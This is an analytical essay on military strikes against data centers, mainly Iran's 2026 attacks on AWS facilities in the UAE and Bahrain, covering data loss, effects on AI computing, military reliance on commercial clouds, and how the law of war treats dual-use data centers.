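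The danger added by a data residency rule depends on its wording. If the rule only requires a copy of the data at home, a company can keep a second copy abroad, but if it bans any copy from leaving the country, every copy is in the same war zone. The company could still use a second provider, since Microsoft and Oracle also run data centers in the Gulf, but it would have to adapt its software to a different cloud. Iran had threatened those two companies too.

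Capacity elsewhere can also run out. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, said that most people underestimate the current shortage of compute, including for inference. Copie's business benefits when Amazon builds more data centers, but the shortage of AI chips is real. The shortage seems to have mattered less for the ordinary computing that made up most of the work in the Gulf, since most customers found room in other regions.

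### Repairs and permanent losses

On March 1, AWS expected to reconnect the first zone within hours, but within days it was warning of a prolonged recovery. An internal memo, reported by the newsletter Big Technology, listed some zones in the UAE and Bahrain as "hard down" and others as "impaired but functioning". According to the memo, which Tom's Hardware quotes, Amazon had no timeline for a return to normal.

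The Bahrain region lost only one zone on March 1, to a power problem. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). By April 30, AWS had suspended billing in both regions and was telling customers that restoration would take several months, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS's notice to customers probably explains CNN's April 30 date.

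The Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported on September 14 that a damaged AWS facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and that AWS had given no date for completing the repairs. The next day, AWS announced that some of the data was permanently lost.

In the UAE, AWS permanently lost data that customers had stored only in mec1-az2, the zone where the first fire broke out. It is still trying to recover resources in the other two zones. AWS now counts all three zones as affected, although drones directly struck sites in only two of them on March 1. In Bahrain, it lost everything that customers had stored only in that region. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". It had "exhausted every option" for restoring data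 that customers had not moved in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

AWS said it could not restore the data and resources that had been on the damaged equipment. It did not say that the sites would stay closed, so that headline overstates its announcement. In the UAE, AWS is replacing the equipment and has promised news on restoring service "in the coming months". The outlook is worse for Bahrain, where AWS plans its next update for early 2027. By then, the region will probably have been offline for at least nine months.

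AWS has not disclosed how many customers lost data, how much they lost, or which attack on Bahrain did the most harm. The region was already completely offline when Iran fired cruise missiles at it in July, so the missiles could not have interrupted any AWS service there. But they may have destroyed servers from which AWS still hoped to recover data, which would help explain why it went from expecting a repair within months to giving up on the data.

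### What is different for AI

An attack on an AI campus would interrupt inference and training differently. Inference is fairly easy to move. If one site goes down, a company can send its users' requests to another site that holds a copy of the model, and most users would notice only a short interruption or a slower reply.

This works only if the other sites have chips to spare. Imagine a company with ten equal sites, each running at 90 percent of capacity. If it loses one, the other nine can do all the work by running at 100 percent. If all ten had been running at 95 percent, about 5 percent of requests would go unserved. The company would then have to limit how much each customer could use, or answer some requests with a smaller model that needs less computing. When chips are scarce, companies have a strong reason to keep them busy, which leaves less spare capacity for an emergency.

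A training run stops when its cluster stops, because thousands of chips are working on the same calculation. Developers plan for this by regularly saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and whatever else they need to resume training. Large runs depend on checkpoints even in peacetime. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware, and still spent more than 90 percent of the time on productive training.

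A training run could lose little work in an attack. If a developer saves a checkpoint every two hours, an interruption erases an hour of work on average. Finding another cluster could take far longer, because clusters large enough for training are rarely idle. On a cluster with half as many chips, the rest of the run would take roughly twice as long. If no cluster were available for three months, the attack would delay the model by three months, however recent the checkpoint.

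The checkpoint also has to survive. A developer that had stored its only copies in mec1-az2 would have had to restart training from the beginning.

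## Whether such attacks weaken an enemy's military

Most of the people known to have been affected by the strikes on Amazon were civilians, such as bank customers and people ordering food. Iran, however, presented the strikes as a way to deny its enemy military support. State television said the IRGC had attacked in March to find out how the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, and in July Iran cited Amazon's services to US military intelligence.

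An attack on a data center weakens an enemy's military only if four conditions hold. The enemy's armed forces must use AI or other cloud software, that software must run at the site attacked, the enemy must be unable to move it elsewhere in time, and losing it must change what the enemy's forces do. If an attacker gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the attack has a one in 16 chance of working. A state with many cheap drones might accept those odds, but it could not plan a campaign that depended on such an attack working.

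### Military use of commercial clouds

The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, worth up to $9 billion. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts Maven, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI.

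Just after the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", US forces reportedly used its AI model, Claude, in the campaign against Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt presume that this work relied on Amazon's data centers, because Amazon is the main cloud provider for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, writes in Asia Times that when a service member uses Claude, the computing usually happens in a secure Amazon cloud that holds secret government data, not on a plane or ship. If so, the US military depends on a part of Amazon's cloud that is separate from the public regions Gulf banks use.

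Israel's armed forces rely on commercial clouds too. Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off its access in fall 2025. Amazon and Google serve the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, whose users include the Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies, according to The Intercept. Ukraine runs Delta, the system its commanders use to follow the battlefield, on the public cloud.

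Modern armed forces, including two that were fighting Iran, depend on commercial clouds. But an attacker also needs to know where the computers are, and they can be far from the fighting. Unit 8200's data, for example, was in the Netherlands, about 2,000 miles from Gaza.

### Where military work runs

A Pentagon contracting rule makes it unlikely that the US military kept much data at Amazon's Gulf sites. Section 239.7602-2 of the Defense Department's purchasing regulations (DFARS) requires cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless it is on Defense Department premises. The official who approves the system's security can authorize another location, but Klonowska and Schmitt knew of no such authorization for the Gulf sites. They also doubt that the military would want to store classified data abroad except on its own bases.

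The companies have built separate facilities for this work. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia, according to The Intercept. Oracle runs sites for the Pentagon in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon has similar regions but keeps their locations secret. Google, however, says the Pentagon also uses its general public cloud.

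The best reason to expect US military computing work in the Gulf is latency, the delay in reaching computers on another continent. The Department of Defense's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* warns that relying on computers in the United States adds latency and makes forces abroad less effective. In 2021 Danielle Metz, a Pentagon technology official, also described network coverage where troops operate as spotty (Lopez, 2021, *More Stable Networks Among DOD Cloud Goals for Outside U.S.*).

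How much latency matters depends on the task. A round trip from the Gulf to the US East Coast probably takes no more than a fifth of a second, judging by Soliman's figures for South Asia, which is farther away. An analyst who asks a language model to summarize a stack of intelligence reports would not notice that delay, because the summary itself takes much longer. The delay matters more in air defense, because in a fifth of a second a drone flying at 115 miles per hour covers about 34 feet, and a ballistic missile at 4,500 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile. Software that guides an interceptor therefore has to run on the interceptor or its launcher, since even a data center in the same country could lose its connection at the wrong moment.

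Some tasks, such as searching live video from many drones, need more computing than a drone can carry, but sending all the video to a data center in Virginia would be slow. A nearby data center would help, but it does not have to be Amazon's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network provider, was testing a private cloud at a base in Hawaii by 2023 (DISA, 2023). A second program, already in use in the Indo-Pacific, puts commercial cloud technology on sturdier equipment at overseas locations (SatNews, 2024). Google sells small modular data centers for use near bases and battlefields.

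The US military can satisfy the data location rule and reduce latency by putting servers on an American base. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, so the military had a secure place for them a short drive from Amazon's servers. The need for low latency is therefore a good reason to expect American military computing in Bahrain, but a much weaker reason to expect it inside an AWS building.

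The American rule does not bind other armed forces. Iran was attacking both the UAE and Bahrain, and Gulf data residency laws encourage public bodies to use data centers in their own countries. Any military work at the AWS sites may well have belonged to local forces. There is no direct evidence for this either, and Klonowska and Schmitt point out that most states are reluctant to give government data to private companies.

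### What Iran could have known

No public evidence shows that any military was using the damaged sites. Klonowska and Schmitt found none in March, and neither did The Intercept or *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. By itself, this absence is weak evidence that no military used them, because armed forces and cloud companies both keep such arrangements secret. It is stronger evidence when combined with a rule that would have required special permission for such use.

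RUSI considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites for military work. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's software runs, and the software can move between data centers. Even the provider may not know what a customer is doing. According to The Intercept, Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their services.

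Iran may have had undisclosed intelligence about what ran in the data centers. But its stated reason in July concerned Amazon's work as a company, and a company could serve the Pentagon from Virginia while running an ordinary commercial cloud in Bahrain. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". That would explain why Iran chose Amazon even if it did not know what the data centers were running.

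The IRGC claimed that it attacked the data centers to learn what they did. An attacker could learn this by hitting a site and watching whether the enemy's air strikes became fewer or less accurate. RUSI thinks Iran would have welcomed such an effect without counting on it. But the method works only if the effect is large enough for Iran to detect. If the strikes don't change, the attacker cannot tell whether the site did no military work or the work moved elsewhere.

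### Whether the work could move

Even if US forces did run an important program at one of the sites in the UAE, denial would succeed only if they lost it for long enough to matter. RUSI's description of cloud work as able to move between regions more or less seamlessly is too optimistic for customers without a copy elsewhere, as the March outage showed. But the US military was better placed than most customers because it had contracts with four cloud companies, cloud regions reserved for it in the United States and equipment on its own bases.

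Security rules make it harder to move military programs to other machines. A program that handles secret data can run only on machines the military has already approved for that purpose, whereas a bank can restart its app on almost any rented machine. If the approved machines were full, officers would have to wait or shut down something less urgent.

A distant backup also depends on a working network. Mohsen Rezaei has threatened undersea cables as well as data centers. If both were attacked, a headquarters in the Gulf might have an intact copy of its software in Virginia but no fast way to reach it. The Pentagon has planned for poor or blocked communications, which DISA gives as a reason for keeping data near the troops even when a copy is already in the cloud.

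According to UNIDIR's analysis, cloud computing can also protect a military's data by spreading it across neutral states, so an enemy that wanted to cut off access might have to strike far outside the war zone. To destroy the Azure servers that Unit 8200 used, for example, Iran would have had to attack the Netherlands, a member of NATO. A wider war would probably have harmed Iran far more than delaying Israeli intelligence work would have helped it.

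### Whether operations suffered

There is no public report that the strikes on Amazon reduced American, Israeli or Gulf operations. Klonowska and Schmitt and The Intercept looked for information on this and found none. The fighting that followed showed no obvious disruption. Between the start of the war and March 23, the UAE's air defenses engaged 1,789 drones, 352 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles, according to a government count that Janes reported. The Israeli air force struck more than 50 targets in northern and central Iran on March 23 and 24, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026).

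These figures rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss, which no military would announce during a war. If officers had to compare satellite images by hand for two days, their choice of targets might get worse even if the number of air strikes did not fall.

The fighting in July is a better test because AWS's entire Bahrain region had been offline since April. US forces still struck Iran on ten consecutive nights, so any American military work that had run there was either unimportant or already running somewhere else. A wish to deny US forces the use of the region is also a poor explanation for Iran's cruise missile attack on July 21, since the region was already offline. Even if Iran didn't believe AWS's status page, anyone could have confirmed the outage by trying to use the region.

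Attacks on data centers could weaken an enemy without interrupting any military computing. RUSI lists depleting air defense stockpiles among Iran's aims. If the UAE fires an interceptor to save a data center, it has one fewer to protect an air base, even if the data center handles only food delivery. But the strikes on Amazon can have done little to deplete those stockpiles. Murphy notes that Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE, and only two are known to have hit data centers.

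### The Bank Sepah strike

Iran could only guess at what ran on Amazon's servers, but the attackers who hit Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11 knew more about their target. Ma (2026) reports in *Iran issues its largest-ever currency denomination* that the bank is the country's largest and pays the salaries of the military and the IRGC. The strike had no known connection with AI, but it shows what attackers can achieve by denying an enemy's military the use of a site it is publicly known to rely on.

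Iran also seemed to have few other ways to pay its forces. Miad Maleki, a former US Treasury official, argued that it could not switch to cash, because banks were already running out of notes every day and informally limiting withdrawals to between $18 and $30. Maleki works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which has long called for more pressure on Iran, but the shortage was real enough that customers lined up for a new 10-million-rial note, worth about $7. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that the attackers may have hoped to encourage defections among the IRGC's lower ranks.

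Some forces were paid late. The Jerusalem Post reported that the strike was expected to stop salary payments "for a period". Two days after the strike, police special units received notice of problems with some members' pay, according to Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines*. Some police then refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in several major cities. On April 5 the bank's network failed again and left it unable to pay IRGC personnel, according to Iran International's *Bank Sepah outage disrupts salary payments to Iran’s IRGC personnel* (2026).

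The missile may not have caused much of this. The police notice announced the third such delay in recent months, and some army personnel had gone unpaid for a second month in a row, so the trouble began before March 11. Iran International's *Desertions, shortages and army-IRGC rift strain Iran’s military* (2026) reported desertion and shortages on March 12, too soon for one missed payment to explain them. All these reports come from an outlet that opposes the government, and the accounts of late pay rely on unnamed sources.

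The banking outages began the day before the strike. The Jerusalem Post attributed them to an apparent cyberattack, while Iranian media blamed a "system switch". IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) argues that damage to one location would not normally disrupt a whole banking network. That argument is persuasive if the building was only a branch, as an Iranian military spokesperson said, but less so if it held the bank's main computers. Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cites an Iranian news agency that called the site an administrative building. Bank cards, at least, still worked on the day of the strike.

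An earlier cyberattack gives some idea of how fast the bank could recover. In June 2025, during Iran's 12-day war with Israel, a pro-Israel hacker group called Predatory Sparrow claimed to have paralyzed Bank Sepah. According to Iran International, the bank rebuilt its systems from partial offline backups and restored basic card service within days. Replacing a destroyed building takes longer than restoring software, but a bank can run its payroll from another building if it has the records. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) still mentioned banking outages in Iran on March 16, five days after the strike. Later outages and cyberattacks make it impossible to trace the missile's effect much further. bne IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack* (2026) reports that by early July, Iran's central bank was insisting that services had returned to normal after another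 attack. The strike most likely delayed some pay by days or weeks.

Iran's forces kept fighting. On March 23, 12 days after the strike, the UAE shot down 16 Iranian drones and 7 ballistic missiles. The UAE's totals for the war up to that day average about 75 drones and 15 ballistic missiles a day, so Iran's fire at the country had probably fallen considerably. But Israel had by then struck Iranian ballistic missile sites more than 600 times, which explains the fall much better than late salaries do. Israeli military intelligence also reported low morale and absenteeism in the IRGC's missile units. Unpaid wages may have contributed, but these units were also under constant bombardment.

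Soldiers can keep fighting for weeks without pay, especially if they expect to be paid later or fear punishment for leaving. An attack on military pay therefore takes time to work, which gives the bank time to recover. Iran's military command also responded on the day of the strike by threatening economic and banking targets in the region that have links to the United States and Israel.

### When denial could work

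An attack on a data center is most likely to weaken an enemy's military when the center is known to serve that military. The clearest examples are the sites in Iowa, Virginia, Chicago and Phoenix that Microsoft and Oracle set aside for the Pentagon. The rule that keeps American military data out of Gulf data centers also concentrates it in a few places. Iran cannot reach these sites with drones launched from its own territory, but saboteurs might be able to attack them, and a country with long-range missiles could.

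Such an attack also weakens an enemy's military only if the enemy has few other sites that can do the same work. If three data centers can each do it, an attacker has to disable all three at about the same time, or the work will move to those still running. A small country that runs its command software from two buildings in the capital, and bans copies abroad, is much more vulnerable than the United States. Ukraine would have been in that position if it had not moved government data abroad at the start of the Russian invasion.

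Attacks on data centers weaken an enemy's military only if chips would be scarce even after the government took computing power from civilians. In a country with 100,000 AI chips, 5,000 of which serve the military, an attacker would have to destroy more than 95,000 before the military ran short, assuming the chips are interchangeable and the network still works. Destroying half would be a disaster for businesses but might not affect the military at all. Real chips are less interchangeable because secret work needs approved sites, but civilians would still bear most of the early losses.

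Russia is closer to this kind of scarcity than the United States is, because Western export controls make it hard for Russia to replace AI chips. Ukraine's strikes in October hit sites with about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, but the Russian state could still reserve part of the remaining capacity, roughly 89 percent, for its armed forces.

Finally, the war has to last long enough for the loss to matter, and how long that is depends on what the site does. If the enemy cannot replace the machines that run its targeting software, it could feel the loss within hours. Destroying a training cluster takes much longer to have an effect, because copies of the finished models keep running elsewhere. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, according to The Intercept. If an attacker had destroyed that site in March, US forces could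 have kept using the version of Claude they already had. The effect would have appeared months later, when a better model arrived late or not at all. That would make little difference in a war of a few weeks. In a war as long as the one in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones and jamming methods, the army that lost its training site could end up with AI models trained for conditions that no longer exist.

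## When the law of war permits an attack on a data center

The law of war permits attacks only on objects that help the enemy fight. This rule binds every side, whoever started the war, so the US and Israeli attack on Iran did not entitle Iran to hit civilian buildings in response. Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security that the law of war applied to the strikes on Amazon because Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an armed conflict with both states.

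### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines military objectives, the objects that armed forces may lawfully attack. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that does not meet both conditions is civilian, and the principle of distinction forbids attacking it.

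Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol, so its text binds them directly. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary, according to *Military objectives*, part of an online legal reference from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the same wording.

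Most data centers could qualify only through their use (what the enemy does there now) or their purpose (what the enemy intends to do there later). A data center that runs targeting software for the enemy's air force passes both parts of the test, because the software helps the air force choose what to bomb and losing it would hinder the bombing.

A data center's past military work is not enough to make it a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an attacker cannot rely on the fact that a site trained an AI model before the armed forces began using the model. By that reasoning, the Amazon data center in Indiana where Anthropic trained Claude did not become a lawful target just because US forces reportedly used Claude against Iran. The data center would become one if it ran Claude for those forces or trained a new version for them.

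A data center that holds only staff records for civilian officials does not qualify as a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers but add nothing to the army's fighting strength. Destroying their records might cost the government money and embarrass it, but the data center contributes nothing to military action.

Many sites fall between these two, and lawyers disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. Under the Pentagon's manual, an indirect contribution is enough, while a study group of the International Law Association required a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the contribution requirement fairly easy to meet. They think the requirement of a definite advantage restrains attackers more, because a merely possible or speculative advantage does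 not meet it.

### Doubt, and the IRGC's explanation

An attacker often does not know who uses a commercial data center, and Iran probably did not know on March 1. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective before they strike, as Buzatu (2026) stresses in *Bombing Clouds*. Under the prevailing view, they must treat the site as civilian if they are still in doubt.

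Attackers can rarely be certain that a data center is being used for military purposes. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, how much doubt the law allows depends on context, including the value of the target, the strength of the evidence and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Intercepted military traffic entering a particular building would be fairly strong evidence, but a general suspicion that armed forces like to use nearby computers would not. Because outsiders can seldom tell which computers in a cloud are running military software, a careful attacker will sometimes have to spare a shared site that is in fact used for military work.

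The IRGC's reported aim in March was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. This does not justify an attack, because the attacker has to establish the target's role beforehand. The knowledge gained cannot count as the military advantage either, because not knowing a building's purpose would then be a reason to bomb it.

Iran later offered a better argument. According to Hickey and colleagues, it claimed that the US military used the sites to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Such use would satisfy both parts of the test if Iran had good evidence of it before March 1, but no public evidence supports the claim.

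Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to make its Bahrain site a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that the site itself must serve the military or be certain to do so in the future. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, take a more permissive view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), arguing that a contract for the military use of a data center's equipment can be enough to show how the enemy intends to use it. But such a contract covers particular equipment, and the Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon gives no reason to single out Bahrain.

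Alcala and Nasu also suggest that servers with the right capabilities could qualify as targets before any army uses them. This is much riskier, because almost any large AI cluster could run military software. If capability were enough, Stargate UAE might become a target on the day its chips were switched on, even if every user were a civilian. Alcala and Nasu try to avoid this result by insisting that nobody should presume such sites are targetable and that an attack must still offer a definite advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt offer a clearer safeguard by requiring near certainty about future use.

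### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Suppose Iran had confirmed that a data center with 1,000 server racks used 50 of them for US targeting software, while the other 950 served banks, shops and a hospital. The building would be dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military users. The law has no category between civilian object and military objective, so the military work would make the building a military objective.

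The attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm. States disagree about whether damage to the 950 civilian racks counts as civilian harm under these rules.

The United States and Israel share the view that once a building that cannot be attacked in parts is a military objective, the whole building is a target, and the attacker can ignore the loss of the civilian server racks. The attacker must still consider the people inside, neighboring buildings, and patients who might die because a hospital lost records stored there. On this view, the attack would be lawful if those risks were small.

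In the ICRC's view, the attacker must also weigh the loss of the 950 racks. It must also consider narrower methods, such as hacking the military servers or hitting only the hall that contains them. If the 50 racks ran software that directed dozens of air strikes a day, and no narrower method would work, the attack could still be lawful. If those racks held old intelligence reports, the attack would probably be excessive.

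Neither view would have helped Iran if it did not know whether any of the racks were military. The building would then count as civilian, and there would be no military advantage to weigh.

The US and Israeli view is easier to apply, because an attacker rarely knows which racks belong to whom, but it gives a few military servers enormous legal consequences. The same dispute arose in 2021, when Israel destroyed a Gaza tower that housed the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. According to Just Security's article collection *Military Objective*, the law professor Adil Haque rejected the reported Israeli position that civilian apartments in such a building need not count.

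Both views leave out much of what civilians lost in March. Klonowska and Schmitt write that mere inconvenience does not count, so trouble reaching a bank account in Dubai would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether an attacker must ever count the loss of a system when no one is physically harmed. An attacker must consider only the effects it could foresee, and the secrecy of cloud systems makes effects harder to foresee.

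Luke Moffett and Alannah Travers take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, arguing that bombing a dual-use data center risks being indiscriminate even if the center does military work, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, a cyberattack on a mostly civilian server farm is indiscriminate if the attacker could have aimed at the military servers alone.

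The Manual's example depends on a narrower method being available, so the comparison is less convincing if the attacker could not have hacked those servers and had to bomb the building to stop them. Moffett and Travers also call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They say the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that the public record does not allow a final judgment.

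### Backups and military advantage

Suppose an army keeps the same satellite images in three data centers and its enemy destroys one. The army has lost no images, and experts disagree about whether the attack offered a definite military advantage.

UNIDIR holds that the attacker must judge the advantage without regard to backups, which makes all three sites potential targets. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that one copy can be a military objective despite the others. But they think the backups reduce the advantage weighed against civilian harm, so an attack on a shared building could easily be excessive. Alcala and Nasu argue that destroying one of several copies might offer no definite advantage, in which case the site would not be a military objective.

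Klonowska and Schmitt's position seems the most workable. The treaty requires attackers to judge the advantage in the circumstances at the time, and the existence of other copies is one of those circumstances. Alcala and Nasu can rely on the same words, but their reading might leave an attacker that wanted to destroy all three copies with no lawful first target, unless it could treat the three strikes as one operation.

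If a hospital can switch to servers in another country within minutes, an attacker can reasonably expect less harm to patients. An attacker that counts these civilian backups but ignores the military's makes its attack look more proportionate than it is.

### Whether data is an object

The strikes on Amazon destroyed customers' data as well as buildings and machines. The lost data counts separately only if it is an "object", the word the treaty uses. Some argue that only physical things are objects. Others reply that deleting a country's pension records could do more harm than destroying an empty warehouse, so the law should protect the records too. UNIDIR (2026), in a study of cyber operations, finds that governments disagree on the question.

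The disagreement matters most for hacking. If data is not an object, a hacker who erases civilian records without damaging a machine may not have attacked a civilian object. A missile strike damages buildings and servers, which are objects on any view, so the usual rules apply, and the status of data affects only how much harm the attacker must count. On the restrictive view, AWS's permanent losses in Bahrain are some replaceable machines, but on the broader view they also include every record that customers could not recover.

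If data is an object, it can be a military objective. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* distinguishes data used for military purposes from essential civilian datasets and enemy propaganda. A file of target coordinates would probably pass the two-part test, but a population register would not. Propaganda is harder to classify, but a video that only raises public morale contributes little to military action.

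### Keeping military work apart

Customary law also requires the defender to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. For data centers, the most effective precaution is to keep military work out of buildings that civilians depend on.

South Korea has a separate Defense Integrated Data Center. When North Korea attacked it, civilian data and services were unaffected, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Amazon makes modular data centers for the Pentagon that can operate separately from its civilian ones. If an army cannot avoid sharing a building with civilians, it could at least choose one that does not hold health or banking data.

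Separating military from civilian computing protects civilians from a missile only if the separation is physical. Cloud companies usually divide customers by software, with passwords and virtual barriers, but these don't stop a fire from destroying everyone's servers. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises technology companies, write that many companies cannot yet separate military work physically. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it capabilities it could not get from state-owned data centers alone. Neither objection is frivolous, because the duty covers only feasible precautions and armed forces may take the success of their operations into account.

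Moffett and Travers compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area and want the same standard to apply. The comparison is persuasive for a new site. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, likewise argue that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts. But separating military servers from civilian ones also reveals to the enemy where the military servers are, which gives an army a reason to prefer a crowded commercial cloud. Even if an army uses one, the attacker still has to obey the rules on proportionality and precautions.

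### Technicians

People who work in a data center are normally civilians, even if the building is a military objective. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's interpretation, the person's act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or to injure protected people or damage protected objects, must directly cause that harm, and must be intended to help one side against the other.

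"Intend" is a simplification, since the ICRC looks at what the act is designed to do. A technician who replaces a failed disk in a shared data center would not meet these conditions, because the repair keeps the whole building running and does not directly harm anyone. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model during an operation comes much closer to meeting them. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy could argue that refining such a model is direct participation.

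Even when the law permits an attacker to bomb a building, the attacker must count the expected deaths of technicians inside it. Both sides of the dual-use dispute accept this. The attacker could therefore be required, as a precaution, to strike at night, when fewer people are at work, if that would achieve the same result.

### Neutral states that host an enemy's computing

A government at war can also store its data in a country that is not at war, as Israel's Unit 8200 did in the Netherlands and Ukraine did elsewhere in Europe. Even if a data center there passed the two-part test, an attack on it would also be a use of force against the host state. The attacker would have to justify that force under the United Nations Charter, normally as self-defense.

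The law of neutrality gives only partial guidance on cloud companies in neutral states. A 1907 Hague convention allows a neutral state to let countries at war use its telegraph and telephone lines, including private ones, if it treats both sides alike. This rule fits a cloud company that only carries an army's messages well. A company that stores the army's intelligence and runs its targeting software does more than a telephone company, and it is unclear whether the neutral state would have to stop it.

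The host government may not know that a data center in its country is running a foreign army's software. Moffett and Travers worry that technology companies, rather than states, could end up deciding where the borders of a conflict lie. A company that moves an army's software to a less busy data center in another country could unintentionally give the enemy a reason to threaten that country.

### The Bank Sepah strike

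Bank Sepah was known to pay Iran's armed forces, so the difficult legal question is whether paying soldiers is closely enough connected to the fighting to count as an effective contribution to military action.

The United States takes an unusually broad view of lawful targets, which includes some objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war, such as sources of money. It once bombed a site where the Islamic State group reportedly stored millions of dollars in cash. A payroll center would fit that approach. Critics reply that almost any profitable business sustains a war through the taxes it pays. On a narrower view, the attacker would have to show that stopping the payments would hinder Iranian operations. It might, because unpaid soldiers may desert, but the effect would be less direct than disabling a weapon or a command system.

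The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect beforehand, so the strike's modest effect does not settle whether it was lawful. The building's contents matter more. If it held the main payroll computers, the United States would probably consider it a lawful target, though states that define such targets more narrowly might not. If it was only a branch, it was almost certainly civilian.

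Bank Sepah also served ordinary customers. Losing access to an account is usually an inconvenience, but Iran was short of banknotes, so a long outage could have left people unable to buy food or medicine. The attackers had to weigh that risk if they could foresee it. Iran responded by threatening banks linked to the United States and Israel, but the threat had no legal effect, since each bank building would have to pass the two-part test itself.

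### The Yandex strikes

Ukraine said it attacked Yandex to respond in kind. That justification is weaker than the case for attacking Bank Sepah, because Article 52(1) of the Protocol, reproduced in *Appendix 5* (2022), forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Even if every Russian strike in Kyiv was unlawful, Ukraine would still need evidence that the Yandex sites contributed to Russia's military action.

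Such evidence may exist. The supercomputers reportedly at Sasovo could train military AI, although Klonowska and Schmitt hold that this capability is not enough. The data center also stands inside the Sasta machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). If the plant supplied arms makers, it could be a military objective in its own right, and Ukraine could treat damage to a separate Yandex building as incidental harm. The plant's role would not explain the strikes at Kaluga and Vladimir.

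Ukraine gave a sounder justification for another attack. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* reports that, according to Ukraine's drone forces, the Russian military was using the data center they struck. Russia likewise claimed that the data centers it hit in Kyiv served Ukraine's armed forces. The law requires military use, but neither side's claim proves it. Russia also weakened its case by calling its campaign a "forced digital detox", as Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports, since the phrase suggests that disrupting civilian life was part of the aim.

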